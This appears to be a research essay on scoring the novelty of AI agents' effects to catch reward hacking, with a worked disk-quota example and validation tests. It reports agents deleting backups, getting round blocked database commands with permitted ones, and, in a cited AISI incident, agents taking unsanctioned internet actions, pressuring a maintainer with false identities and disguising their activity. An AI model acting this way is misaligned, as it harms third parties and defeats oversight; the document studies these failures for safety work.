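| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
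| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose results are the clearest. The action penalty prevented the disaster but never improved on the base policy, while the occupancy penalty did almost as well as training on the true reward. With KL penalties, the figures were −73.4 for actions and −48.9 for occupancy, so the choice between actions and states mattered much more than the choice of formula.

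The table shows results for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer who has only the proxy couldn't choose it this way. In the glucose simulator, the chi-squared occupancy penalty scored between −164.0 and about −47.5 depending on its strength, and the strongest penalty tested (−113.3) did worse than the base policy. The table's results also use states and actions together. With states alone, the chi-squared penalty did better in the pandemic simulator (−10.68) but scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than the action penalty.

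### When the two distances coincide

In single-turn chat, a penalty on actions is the same as a penalty on occupancy. The prompt is the only state and the response is the only action, so there are no later states for a small difference to affect. This is why the chat row has only one figure. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ once developers trained language-model agents over many turns or with tools.

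Whether they differ depends on how the developer defines a state. The researchers prove that the KL versions also coincide, apart from a scaling factor, when the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Both conditions hold for a model writing one token at a time if the state is all the text so far.

The same problem arises for an agent with tools if the developer counts the full transcript as part of the state. Two wordings of a plan then lead to different states even when both leave the same calendar, so the occupancy measure, like a text score, treats them as different plans. To avoid this, the state should describe the calendar, mailbox and permissions without recording how they came to be that way. A version of the measure that uses only states is preferable to one that also uses actions, because the actions contain the wording.

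### When no penalty separates exploits from improvements

An exploit usually takes an agent away from the base policy's usual states, but a better way of doing the task may do so too. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether an occupancy penalty could tell the two apart. They compared three policies in each of four gridworlds:

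- *Frozen* is the reference policy, which stopped learning after practice in a version of the gridworld without the exploit.
- *Hacking* went on to learn from the flawed reward.
- *Oracle* learned from the true reward.

The penalised score of a policy is its observed reward $J$ minus $\lambda D$, where $D$ is the divergence of its occupancy measure from Frozen's and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A useful $\lambda$ has to put Oracle above both of the others. Using the policies' initials, this requires

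$$J_O - \lambda D_O > J_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_O - \lambda D_O > J_H - \lambda D_H$$

Suppose Frozen earns 10, Oracle earns 14 at a distance of 4, and Hacking earns 20 at a distance of 5. Oracle beats Frozen only if $\lambda$ is below 1 and beats Hacking only if $\lambda$ is above 6, so no penalty strength satisfies both conditions. If Hacking were at a distance of 12 instead, any $\lambda$ between 0.75 and 1 would satisfy both.

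The researchers estimated the occupancy measures from 1,000 runs and repeated the test with 10 random seeds. They also tried two ways of turning the agents' estimates of each action's value into a policy. A *soft* policy makes higher-valued actions more likely, and an *ε-greedy* policy nearly always takes the best action but chooses at random 5% of the time. The table shows the share of seeds for which some $\lambda$ worked:

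| Policy | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear more valuable than diamonds, no penalty strength worked. Even where the penalty did work, it might not be usable in practice, since different seeds could need different strengths.

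This only partly tests the method in *Correlated Proxies*, because Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies and didn't train any with the penalty. Training might have found a fourth policy that was safe and somewhat better than Frozen. They were also proposing a rival method, which screens each new experience before the agent learns from it. But their result is consistent with the earlier theory. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a policy improves both rewards but their theorem can't guarantee any improvement.

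Both studies include a tomato gridworld, and their results probably differ because they used different reference policies. Laidlaw and colleagues took a policy trained on the true reward and made it act randomly 10% of the time, so it was close to the best legitimate policy. Frozen learned in a gridworld without the exploit, and the researchers note that such policies transfer only imperfectly. A real improvement looks more like an exploit when the reference policy is further from good behaviour.

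If Oracle and Hacking both change the environment in ways that Frozen never did, a novelty score should correctly be high for both. A high score therefore doesn't distinguish improvements from exploits, and a developer who used it to block plans would lose the improvements too.

The theorem is also weakest for the most novel effects, because it applies only if the base policy might also visit every state the new policy visits and take the same actions there. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the approach by training against the worst true reward compatible with the correlation. They point out that the correlation doesn't limit the true reward in states the base policy never visits, so the reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

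### How many base-model runs a rare effect needs

A language model supplies the probability of an action but not the probability of a missing archive. To estimate the latter, the developer has to run the base model repeatedly from the same starting state and count. Suppose an effect doesn't occur in any of $n$ independent runs. The highest probability that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a result 5% of the time:

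$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Base-model runs without the effect | 95% upper bound on its probability | Surprisal of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.8 nats |
| 20 | 14% | 2.0 nats |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 nats |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.6 nats |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 nats |

Five clean runs are thus compatible with an effect that occurs almost half the time. The base model erases the archive in 2% of runs, so five runs would show no losses about 90% of the time, while 300 runs would show about six. For larger samples, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so reducing it tenfold requires ten times as many runs. The last column shows the most novelty that a developer can claim. With 20 base-model runs, a developer can't claim a surprisal above 2.0 nats, however strange the effect looks.

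If the developer has both models' action probabilities, they can sometimes use *importance sampling*, which needs fewer runs. The developer runs the new policy, which produces the effect often, and weights each run by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the new policy. In the archive example, the runs that erase the archive have weights between 0.01 and 0.07. A hundred runs would usually estimate the base model's 2% chance of erasing the archive to within about 0.3 percentage points, whereas a hundred runs of the base model would contain only about two erasures. But the method fails when the two models' probabilities for whole runs differ enormously. If the log ratios vary by 20 nats from run to run, some runs get hundreds of millions of times the weight of others, and a single run can determine the estimate. The large ratios that Zhu and colleagues found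 suggest that this would often happen with trained agents.

A classifier can also estimate the divergence between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to tell whether a state-action pair came from the new policy or the base policy. With equal numbers of examples from each, a probability of 0.9 for the new policy implies that the pair is nine times as common under the new policy as under the base policy. In the glucose simulator, these estimates were close to the exact ratios. But a classifier has to extrapolate when the base policy supplies no similar examples, as with the most novel effects. Liu and colleagues stress that robustness to reward hacking depends on accurate occupancy estimates.

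Finally, an effect that is missing from the sample may not be unusual for the base model, because outcomes that are individually rare can be common as a group. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next run has an unseen outcome is roughly the share of sampled runs whose outcome occurred exactly once. If 30 of 300 base-model runs ended in a state that no other run reached, about 10% of further base-model runs will end in a state missing from the sample. A developer who flagged every such state as novel would flag these runs too, even though the model had not changed.

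## A worked example with five plans

This constructed example uses a few simple facts to show how much a novelty score depends on earlier choices. No agent ran the five plans, and readers can work out every score by hand.

A software build fails because its disk is full. The disk is part of a larger drive and has a size limit, or quota, which the agent can change. The developer runs the base model five times on the task of getting the build to pass, with these effects:

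1. {build, temp}
2. {build, temp, logs}
3. {build, logs}
4. {build, temp, cache}
5. {build, temp}

"Build" means that the build now passes, and every other word names something the agent cleared. The developer wants to score five new plans against these runs:

| Plan | What the agent does | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clears the temporary files with an unusual script | {build, temp} |
| B | Deletes the backup | {build, backup} |
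| C | Raises the quota and deletes nothing | {build, quota raised} |
| D | Clears the temporary files and leaves behind four session files with random names | {build, temp, four file names} |
| E | Clears the logs | {build, logs} |

Plan B is realistic. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) told agents that a database's disk was 95% full and asked them to reduce the usage. The agents ran on four small open-weight models and worked with nine database programs in their default configurations. In 324 trials, they damaged or deleted a backup copy of the orders 72 times and the audit log 53 times. The researchers took these figures from differences in the databases' state, not from the agents' own accounts.

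### Comparing the commands

The usual command for clearing the temporary files is `rm -rf /srv/build/tmp/*`. We can compare another command with it using the earlier word-overlap distance, with single tokens instead of bigrams. The distance is one minus the fraction of the two commands' distinct tokens that appear in both.

The usual command has six tokens: rm, -rf, srv, build, tmp and \*. Plan A's script has seven: python, import, shutil, rmtree, srv, build and tmp. They share three of ten distinct tokens. Plan B uses the usual command with "backup" in place of "tmp", so it shares five of seven:

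$$d_A = 1 - \frac{3}{10} = 0.70, \qquad d_B = 1 - \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.29$$

Comparing commands therefore makes plan A look more than twice as unusual as plan B, although A has the most common effect and B destroys the backup. If the logs are in /srv/build/logs, plan E's command also scores 0.29, so the distance between commands can't separate clearing the logs from deleting the backup.

The same problem arises with real commands. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of identifying when two commands in Bash, the usual command language on Linux, do the same job. BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, identified only 39% of 300 equivalent pairs. GPT-4 identified 51% from the commands alone and 91% when it was also given their output.

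BLEU almost never classified non-equivalent commands as equivalent, but the test made that error easy to avoid. The researchers created the non-equivalent pairs by matching each command with one from a different task, so few pairs would have differed by a single important word, as plan B and the usual command do.

Agents also switch between commands that have the same effect. In some of the disk-space trials, Kaya and colleagues restricted the agents' permissions so that the database refused commands to empty or drop a whole table. The agents then deleted rows from the same table with a permitted command in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found a similar weakness in filters that block dangerous commands, since a filter that stops `rm` doesn't stop a Python script that deletes the same files.

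Even identical commands can have different effects. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of why GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted some users' files. The model tried to set the variable HOME, which normally points to the user's home directory, to a temporary directory, but deleted the home directory by mistake. A command to delete whatever HOME points to reads the same whether HOME points to the temporary directory or the home directory, so the text distance between the two commands would be 0.

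### Comparing the effects

The same formula works for effects if we count facts instead of tokens. For example, plan B and run 1 share "build" out of three distinct facts (build, temp and backup), so their distance is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. The distances to all five runs are:

| Plan | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
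| C | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| D | 2/3 | 5/7 | 6/7 | 5/7 | 2/3 |
| E | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

The novelty score is the average distance to the nearest runs, as in novelty search, here with $k = 3$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A &: \tfrac{1}{3}\left(0 + 0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.11\\
B \text{ and } C &: \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.67\\
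D &: \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{5}{7}\right) \approx 0.68\\
E &: \tfrac{1}{3}\left(0 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.33
\end{aligned}
$$

Plan A now has the lowest score because its effects match those of runs 1 and 5. That match depends on how much detail the word "temp" covers. The usual command empties the folder, while Python's `rmtree` also removes the folder itself. If the developer recorded the missing folder as a separate fact, plan A would no longer match any run exactly.

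Plans B and C tie because each adds one fact that no base-model run contains, and the formula gives every fact the same weight, whether it is a deleted backup or a higher quota.

Plan E scores 0.33 even though run 3 had exactly the same effects. That comes from the choice of $k$. With $k = 1$, plans A and E both score 0 and the other three each score 0.67. With $k = 5$, plan E rises to 0.48.

Adding ordinary effects to a plan with an unusual one can also lower its score. If plan B cleared the temporary files as well as deleting the backup, its distances to the nearest runs would be 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. Its score would fall from 0.67 to 0.39, even though it would still delete the backup.

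Five runs are also far too few to show that plan B is rare for the base model, and a sixth run that deleted only the backup would reduce plan B's score to 0.44.

### Four random file names

Plan D has the highest score, but it differs from plan A only in its session files. Each random file name counts as a new fact, so the score depends on how many files the software happens to create. Plan D would score 0.62 with three files, which is below plan B, and 0.95 with 40.

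Plan D's narrow lead over plan B also depends on counting "build", which every run and every plan includes. Counting it keeps plan B's distance from any run well below 1. Without "build", plan B shares nothing with the base-model runs and scores 1, while plan D scores 0.81 because it still shares "temp" with its three nearest runs.

If the developer repeats plan D and drops the facts that change between runs, only {build, temp} remains, and the score is 0.11, the same as plan A's.

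Alternatively, the developer can replace the four names with a single fact, "session files left behind", which gives a score of 0.39. The better choice depends on whether anyone cares about leftover files, which the formula can't determine. The plan that clears the temporary files and deletes the backup also scores 0.39, because both plans add one new fact to {build, temp}.

Benchmarks that grade agents on state changes have to handle random values too. *Agent-Diff* lets the task designer list fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. This works for changing values in known fields, but plan D creates new files, so an ignore rule for plan D would have to cover the file names.

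*AgentSkiller* (2026), a system for generating agent tasks, compares the changes made by the agent with those in a correct solution, instead of comparing final states. The agent passes if its changes include all the required ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{gold}} \subseteq \Delta_{\text{agent}}$$

Suppose the required changes are {build, temp}. Plan D passes regardless of what its session files are called, but so does a plan that clears the temporary files and deletes the backup. The benchmark's description allows only valid extra operations, but this rule alone doesn't check whether they are valid. The rule is suitable for testing whether the agent did the job, but a novelty score must also account for the extra changes.

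Random names are an extreme case of descriptor dimensions unrelated to the task. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that novelty search can perform poorly if the descriptor includes such dimensions, and adds a reward for task performance to counter this. That reward wouldn't separate plan D from plan A, because both make the build pass.

### Adding a measure of impact

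Relative reachability, the average loss in how easily an agent can reach each possible state, gives a different ranking. Suppose the developer tracks only whether the logs exist, whether the backup exists and whether the quota has been raised, which gives eight possible states. Assume that deletions are permanent, that the agent can lower the quota again, and that the measure doesn't discount states that take longer to reach.

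If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all eight states. After plan B, it can never reach the four states with a backup, so the loss is 4/8, or 0.5. Plan E also scores 0.5, because it rules out the four states with logs. Plan C scores 0 because the agent can reverse it, and plans A and D score 0 because they don't affect any of the three facts.

Plans B and C tie on novelty because of the reference set and the equal weights. Plans B and E tie on impact because both deletions are assumed to be permanent. Two of the base-model runs also cleared the logs, which lowers plan E's novelty but not its impact.

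Plan A's score of zero depends on which facts the developer tracks. If the developer tracked the temporary files as a fourth fact and their deletion was also permanent, there would be 16 states, and plan A would rule out eight of them. Plans A, B, D and E would then all score 0.5.

Discounting changes the scores too. If each change takes one step and each step multiplies reachability by 0.9, plan C scores 0.05, because the agent needs an extra step to return to a state with the original quota. The scores for plans B and E fall slightly, to 0.45.

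Whether a deletion is permanent depends on the software. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, 62 of 432 trials on the database program Cassandra initially lost protected records, but Cassandra's automatic snapshots made it possible to restore them all. ClickHouse, another database program, normally lets users restore a table within eight minutes of dropping it. Dropping a backup there would have an impact of 0 during those eight minutes and 0.5 afterward.

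A yes-or-no label can also hide how much effort recovery takes. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files. Among the cases with known outcomes, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, 31% were easy to undo, and 29% required substantial work, such as restoring from backups. Without discounting, relative reachability would treat the last two groups alike. Their filesystem, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them, so plans B and E would have no impact there until then.

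### A coarser description

Suppose the developer describes effects using only two facts, "build passes" and "space freed". Plans A, B, D and E then have the same description as all five base-model runs, so their distance to every run is 0. This assumes that the session files are smaller than the temporary files that plan D cleared. Plan C makes the build pass without freeing any space, so it shares one of the two facts and scores 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

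| Plan | Novelty, all facts | Novelty, random names dropped | Impact | Novelty, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |

Plan B's novelty falls from 0.67 to 0 because the description no longer specifies what the agent deleted. The plan's actions, its consequences and the reference set are unchanged. Collecting more base-model runs or changing $k$ wouldn't make the score account for the backup.

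The coarser description suits some purposes. Someone looking for alternatives to deleting files would be right to pick out plan C and treat the other four as variations on one method. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) points out that novelty search is often practical because many different candidates produce the same behaviour. It also says that the most challenging part of the method is describing behaviours so that they can be compared. For an audit, the developer would need either to know beforehand that backups matter or to keep the full state diff and look for facts that no earlier run contains.

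Such a choice changed the ranking of databases in the study by Kaya and colleagues. When they counted lost backup copies as well as lost original records, permanent loss was most frequent on MySQL and SQLite, at about 15% of trials each. When they counted only original records, it was most frequent on Valkey, at 11%, and MySQL fell to 7%.

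## How a novelty score would be validated, and what stands in the way

In the worked example, plan B's novelty was 0.67 under one description of its effects and 0 under another. Both calculations were correct, so choosing between the scores requires comparing them with evidence from outside the formula, such as the judgments of people who know the system. Psychologists developed methods for this because they test things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Researchers now apply those methods to AI evaluations.

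### Reliability and validity

A score is *reliable* if repeating the measurement gives similar results. It has *construct validity* if it supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. Reliability is necessary for construct validity but not sufficient. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while covering only part of its target. For example, the coarser description of plan B would give a novelty of 0 every time.

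*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides the evidence for validity into several kinds. Applied to novelty, they are:

- *Content validity*: the score covers every kind of effect that matters. A record of the calendar database alone lacks it.
- *Criterion validity*: the score agrees with an outside standard, such as expert rankings now or the findings of an investigation later.
- *Convergent validity*: the score correlates with other measures of the same thing.
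- *Discriminant validity*: the score doesn't simply follow measures of something else, such as the length of a run.

A score can fail by leaving out part of what it should measure, as when it missed plan B's deleted backup, or by responding to something irrelevant, as when plan D's random file names raised it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls these failures *construct underrepresentation* and *construct-irrelevant variance*.

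Many published benchmarks omit such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

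### Tests and pass conditions

A designer could test a novelty score as follows. The numerical thresholds are suggestions, and the designer should fix them before seeing any results.

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Repeats of one plan | At least 90% of the variance in scores comes from differences between plans |
| Different routes to the same effects | Scores differ no more than they do between repeats |
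| One added effect | The score rises in at least 95% of cases, by more than the usual difference between repeats, even when plans and reference runs are varied |
| Expert rankings based on state diffs | The score agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another |
| Independence | The score separates ordinary from unusual effects among plans with similar length, text distance, impact and task reward |
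| Selection and training | Experts still find the plans novel after someone has selected them by score or trained an agent on it |
| Known cases | Runs that investigators independently found unusual rank near the top |

### Repeats and routes

For the repeat test, the designer runs each plan's recorded actions several times in a sandbox and scores every run against the same reference set. If $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation between plans and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation between repeats of one plan, the share of variance due to the plans is

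$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_R^2}$$

With standard deviations of 0.2 between plans and 0.05 between repeats, the share is 0.94 and the score passes. Plan D would be a hard case if the number of session files varied between repeats. The designer should also check that the repeats had the same effects, because if one repeat loses data and the others don't, the scores should differ.

The route test uses plans that reach the same state in different ways. A designer could adapt an experiment that Setia and colleagues ran on judges of harm. In two tasks, they kept the agent's command and the resulting state identical but asked for five kinds of narration, from none to a full account of the action as authorised. They repeated each combination three times, giving six runs for each kind of narration. The judge that inspected the environment reported harm in all 30 runs. The judge that read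 the trajectory reported harm in four of six runs when the agent had to confirm that it had followed instructions, and in one of six when the agent also had to claim authorisation. With so few runs, that drop could be chance (p = 0.24).

A program that scores only state diffs passes this narration test automatically. The route test, in which different commands should produce the same result, is harder because the commands often leave slightly different states, and someone has to decide beforehand which differences to ignore. Validation also needs opposite cases, in which the same command has different effects in two environments, because a score that gave every plan 0.5 would pass the route test but fail these cases.

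### Detecting one more effect

A designer could adapt the tiered test that Lee and colleagues used for diversity. The designer would take plans with more and more ordinary effects, add one new effect to each, and check whether the score rises.

The distance from the worked example always rises, but sometimes by very little. Suppose a plan has $m$ effects that exactly match an earlier run. If we add an effect that no earlier run had, the two share $m$ of $m+1$ facts, so the distance to that run is

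$$1 - \frac{m}{m+1} = \frac{1}{m+1}$$

| Ordinary effects in the plan | Distance after adding one new effect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

If repeats of the same plan typically differ by 0.05, the score can't reliably detect a deleted backup among 20 ordinary changes. The score would therefore fail this test on long tasks even if it passed on short ones. Counting the facts that appear in no reference run would avoid this problem, but the count is more sensitive to random file names.

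### Agreement with people who know the environment

Experts should see each plan's state diff and a summary of the reference runs, but not the agent's plan or explanation, because unusual wording could influence their judgment. The researchers can ask the experts which of two plans changed the environment in a less familiar way.

Bhushan and colleagues made a similar task easier by asking annotators to compare an agent's solution only with the agent's earlier solutions, not with the whole field of machine learning. Their three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.724, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. We can't expect a novelty score to agree with experts much more than they agree with each other.

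Experts may also confuse novelty with harm, because a deleted backup looks alarming even if agents delete backups every week. The set of plans they rank should therefore include some with familiar harmful effects and some with new harmless ones. If experts rank the harmful plans as more novel, the instructions need revising before anyone compares the rankings with a score.

Small samples make the results imprecise. In the study by Lee and colleagues, annotators agreed on 80% of 80 pairs. The usual 95% margin of error for this result is

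$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{80}} \approx 0.088$$

or about 9 percentage points either way. Results between 71% and 89% would be compatible with it. Their language-model judge matched the human labels on 85% of the same pairs, so these data don't show that the judge was more consistent than a person.

This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but four pairs came from each of 20 problems. If agreement were correlated at 0.2 between pairs from the same problem, the variance would be 1.6 times as large and the margin about 11 points. With independent pairs and 80% agreement, a designer would need about 250 pairs for a margin of 5 points and 700 for a margin of 3.

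### Ruling out other explanations

A score can match experts' judgments for the wrong reason. If most plans with unusual effects are also long, a score that measures length will appear to work. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, show how often something like this may happen in AI evaluation. They collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks with technical problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

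Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often disagreed, while benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge ranked models so similarly that the two concepts were hard to tell apart. Across three concepts that had benchmarks in more than one scoring format, a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the only distinction was between scoring by a language model and all other formats, the format's coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept no longer predicted similarity.

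They also devised a test for individual benchmarks. It subtracts a benchmark's average correlation $|\rho|$ with others of its claimed concept from its average correlation with those of a rival concept:

$$\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{rival}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{claimed}}$$

A positive difference means that the benchmark behaves more like the rival. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, the difference between reasoning and bias was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong because it reasons poorly or because it is biased.

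The method can also support a benchmark. For OR-Bench, which measures *over-refusal* (a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests), the difference was between −0.62 and −0.52 for each of three rival capability concepts.

Applying this test to novelty requires several other measures of novel effects, and none has been validated. Counts, pseudo-counts and nearest-neighbour distances could all be used, but if they relied on the same state diff, they might agree because they all miss the same effects. Expert rankings would provide better evidence because they use a different method.

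Designers can also choose test plans that separate the possible explanations for a high score. For example, they could collect both short and long plans, with ordinary and unusual effects at each length, then check that the score detects the unusual effects in both groups. They could do the same for text distance, impact and task reward. A score can pass this test and still correlate with length in ordinary use, because a longer run has more opportunities to change something.

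*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of AI agents' writing on an online platform, notes that embedding distance varies with topic, genre, length and a model's characteristic phrasing, as well as with novelty. A novelty score that used embeddings of state diffs could have the same problem if, for example, different programs described the same change in different words.

### Selection and training

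Suppose a developer draws 100 plans for a task and keeps the one with the highest novelty score. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If expert ratings also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$ with the scores, experts should rate the selected plan about

$$2.5\,r$$

standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.73, that is 1.8. If their actual rating averages only 0.5, then the score works for ordinary plans but fails for those that a search selects.

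Training an agent on a novelty score is a harder test of the score, because the agent can learn to exploit it, as the small model that Lee and colleagues trained did with its judge. A rise in the score therefore doesn't show that the agent's plans have become more novel. After training, the developer has to check the score against experts' judgments or a measure kept out of training.

### A test with known cases

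Another way to validate a score is to check whether it picks out runs that investigators have already found unusual. The most suitable recent cases come from the *Incident Report* published in August 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

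The published totals imply this distribution:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator could calculate novelty scores for all 122 runs and then estimate the chance that a random run with unsanctioned actions scores higher than a random run without them. This chance is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. However, a "score" that was 1 for every Mythos 5 run and 0 for every other run would achieve

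$$\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{78}{112} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{34}{112} + \frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{78}{112}\right) \approx 0.80$$

if ties count as half. A result of 0.80 on the full set would therefore show nothing about effects. The evaluator should compare the nine Mythos 5 runs with the other 34 from the same model. A result of 0.80 there would be more meaningful, but its margin of error would be about 0.18 either way, even if the runs were independent.

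The 19 actions weren't independent. AISI says that they formed a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity. One agent left accounts and other material online with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. The runs also took place under different conditions. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope.

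The test would also depend on what the evaluator recorded. The agents never broke out of their sandboxes, and most of the relevant changes were on public websites, so a state diff of the sandbox would miss them. The agent that submitted the malicious code later edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and a final snapshot of the website might not reveal those edits. AISI's security team first noticed unusual data leaving its systems. A useful record would therefore have to include network traffic and the content that agents posted.

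"Unsanctioned" is only a rough label for "novel", because it describes whether an action was permitted rather than whether it was new. Reusing another agent's fake account is unsanctioned but has a precedent. One of the other 112 runs might contain an ingenious solution within the rules, and this test would count its high score as a mistake. Experts should examine such runs before anyone decides that the score is wrong.

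AISI also found the cases by scanning transcripts automatically and then reviewing them manually, so it could have missed effects that looked ordinary in the text. The test would then be unfair to a score based on effects, which should be better at finding those cases. AISI is best placed to run the test because it has the records. It also plans to work with METR, another evaluation organisation, on an independent review. A good result would be promising but would come from one task and mostly from one model.

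### The nearest candidates

No published score for the novelty of a plan's effects appears to have passed these tests. The nearest candidate is the GPT-5 judge that Bhushan and colleagues used to rate machine-learning solutions. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.732 with human ratings (95% interval 0.675 to 0.781). Removing the examples, the procedure or the rules for unusual cases from the judge's prompt reduced the correlation to between 0.684 and 0.712, so the result doesn't depend on one exact prompt.

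The judge's errors had almost no correlation with the length of a plan (−0.032) or its code (−0.074), after accounting for the human rating. With 300 episodes, these figures have a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, so a weak link is still possible. The errors didn't grow as a run continued. Compared with another model's ratings, GPT-5's were more generous to Qwen's solutions than to its own, so it showed no sign of favouring its own work. Changes in novelty had almost no correlation with changes in task performance, which is good evidence that the two measures are different.

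But the ratings compare plans and code, not effects, so the method hasn't undergone the tests of routes and added effects described here. Bhushan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for high ratings to encourage exploration. Their correlation comes from runs without such rewards, so it can't show whether the ratings would remain accurate with them.

*InnoGym*'s score for methods has weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues report average novelty for three agent designs on ten tasks:

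| Agent design | Average novelty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MLAB | 39.58 | 22.08 to 56.25 |
| CodeAct | 32.92 | 14.58 to 51.25 |
| AIDE | 23.33 | 7.50 to 40.83 |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The averages also count every failed attempt as zero novelty, so an agent can rank higher by producing valid solutions more often. The score would probably fail the test of independence from task reward.

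MUTATE, the benchmark by Park and colleagues, involves actions in an environment, but it counts only routes that its designers listed beforehand. The researchers also tried an existing agent design, EscapeAgent, with four of the models. It found more routes than their basic agent, but it took many more steps and its actions received lower originality ratings with every model. The route count may therefore partly reflect how long an agent keeps trying. Since the route count rose while the originality ratings fell, the designer of a novelty score would also have to decide which measure is closer to novelty.

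### Practical obstacles

The most immediate obstacle is the lack of labelled data, as there appears to be no public set of state diffs that experts have ranked by novelty. If three experts each spent ten minutes on each of 250 pairs of plans, labelling would take 125 hours in total, which many research groups could manage. But people who know Priya's office can't judge changes to a database cluster, so each kind of environment would need its own experts.

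Most agent benchmarks check whether the agent completed the task, and their records often omit everything else. According to Setia and colleagues, even language models that inspected the environment had been used only to check task completion until the team's own study of harm. Designers could fix this by saving full snapshots and logs. *Agent-Diff* and SABench already record unexpected changes, so researchers could start with those. But Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and a score that works in a simplified office may not work in a real one.

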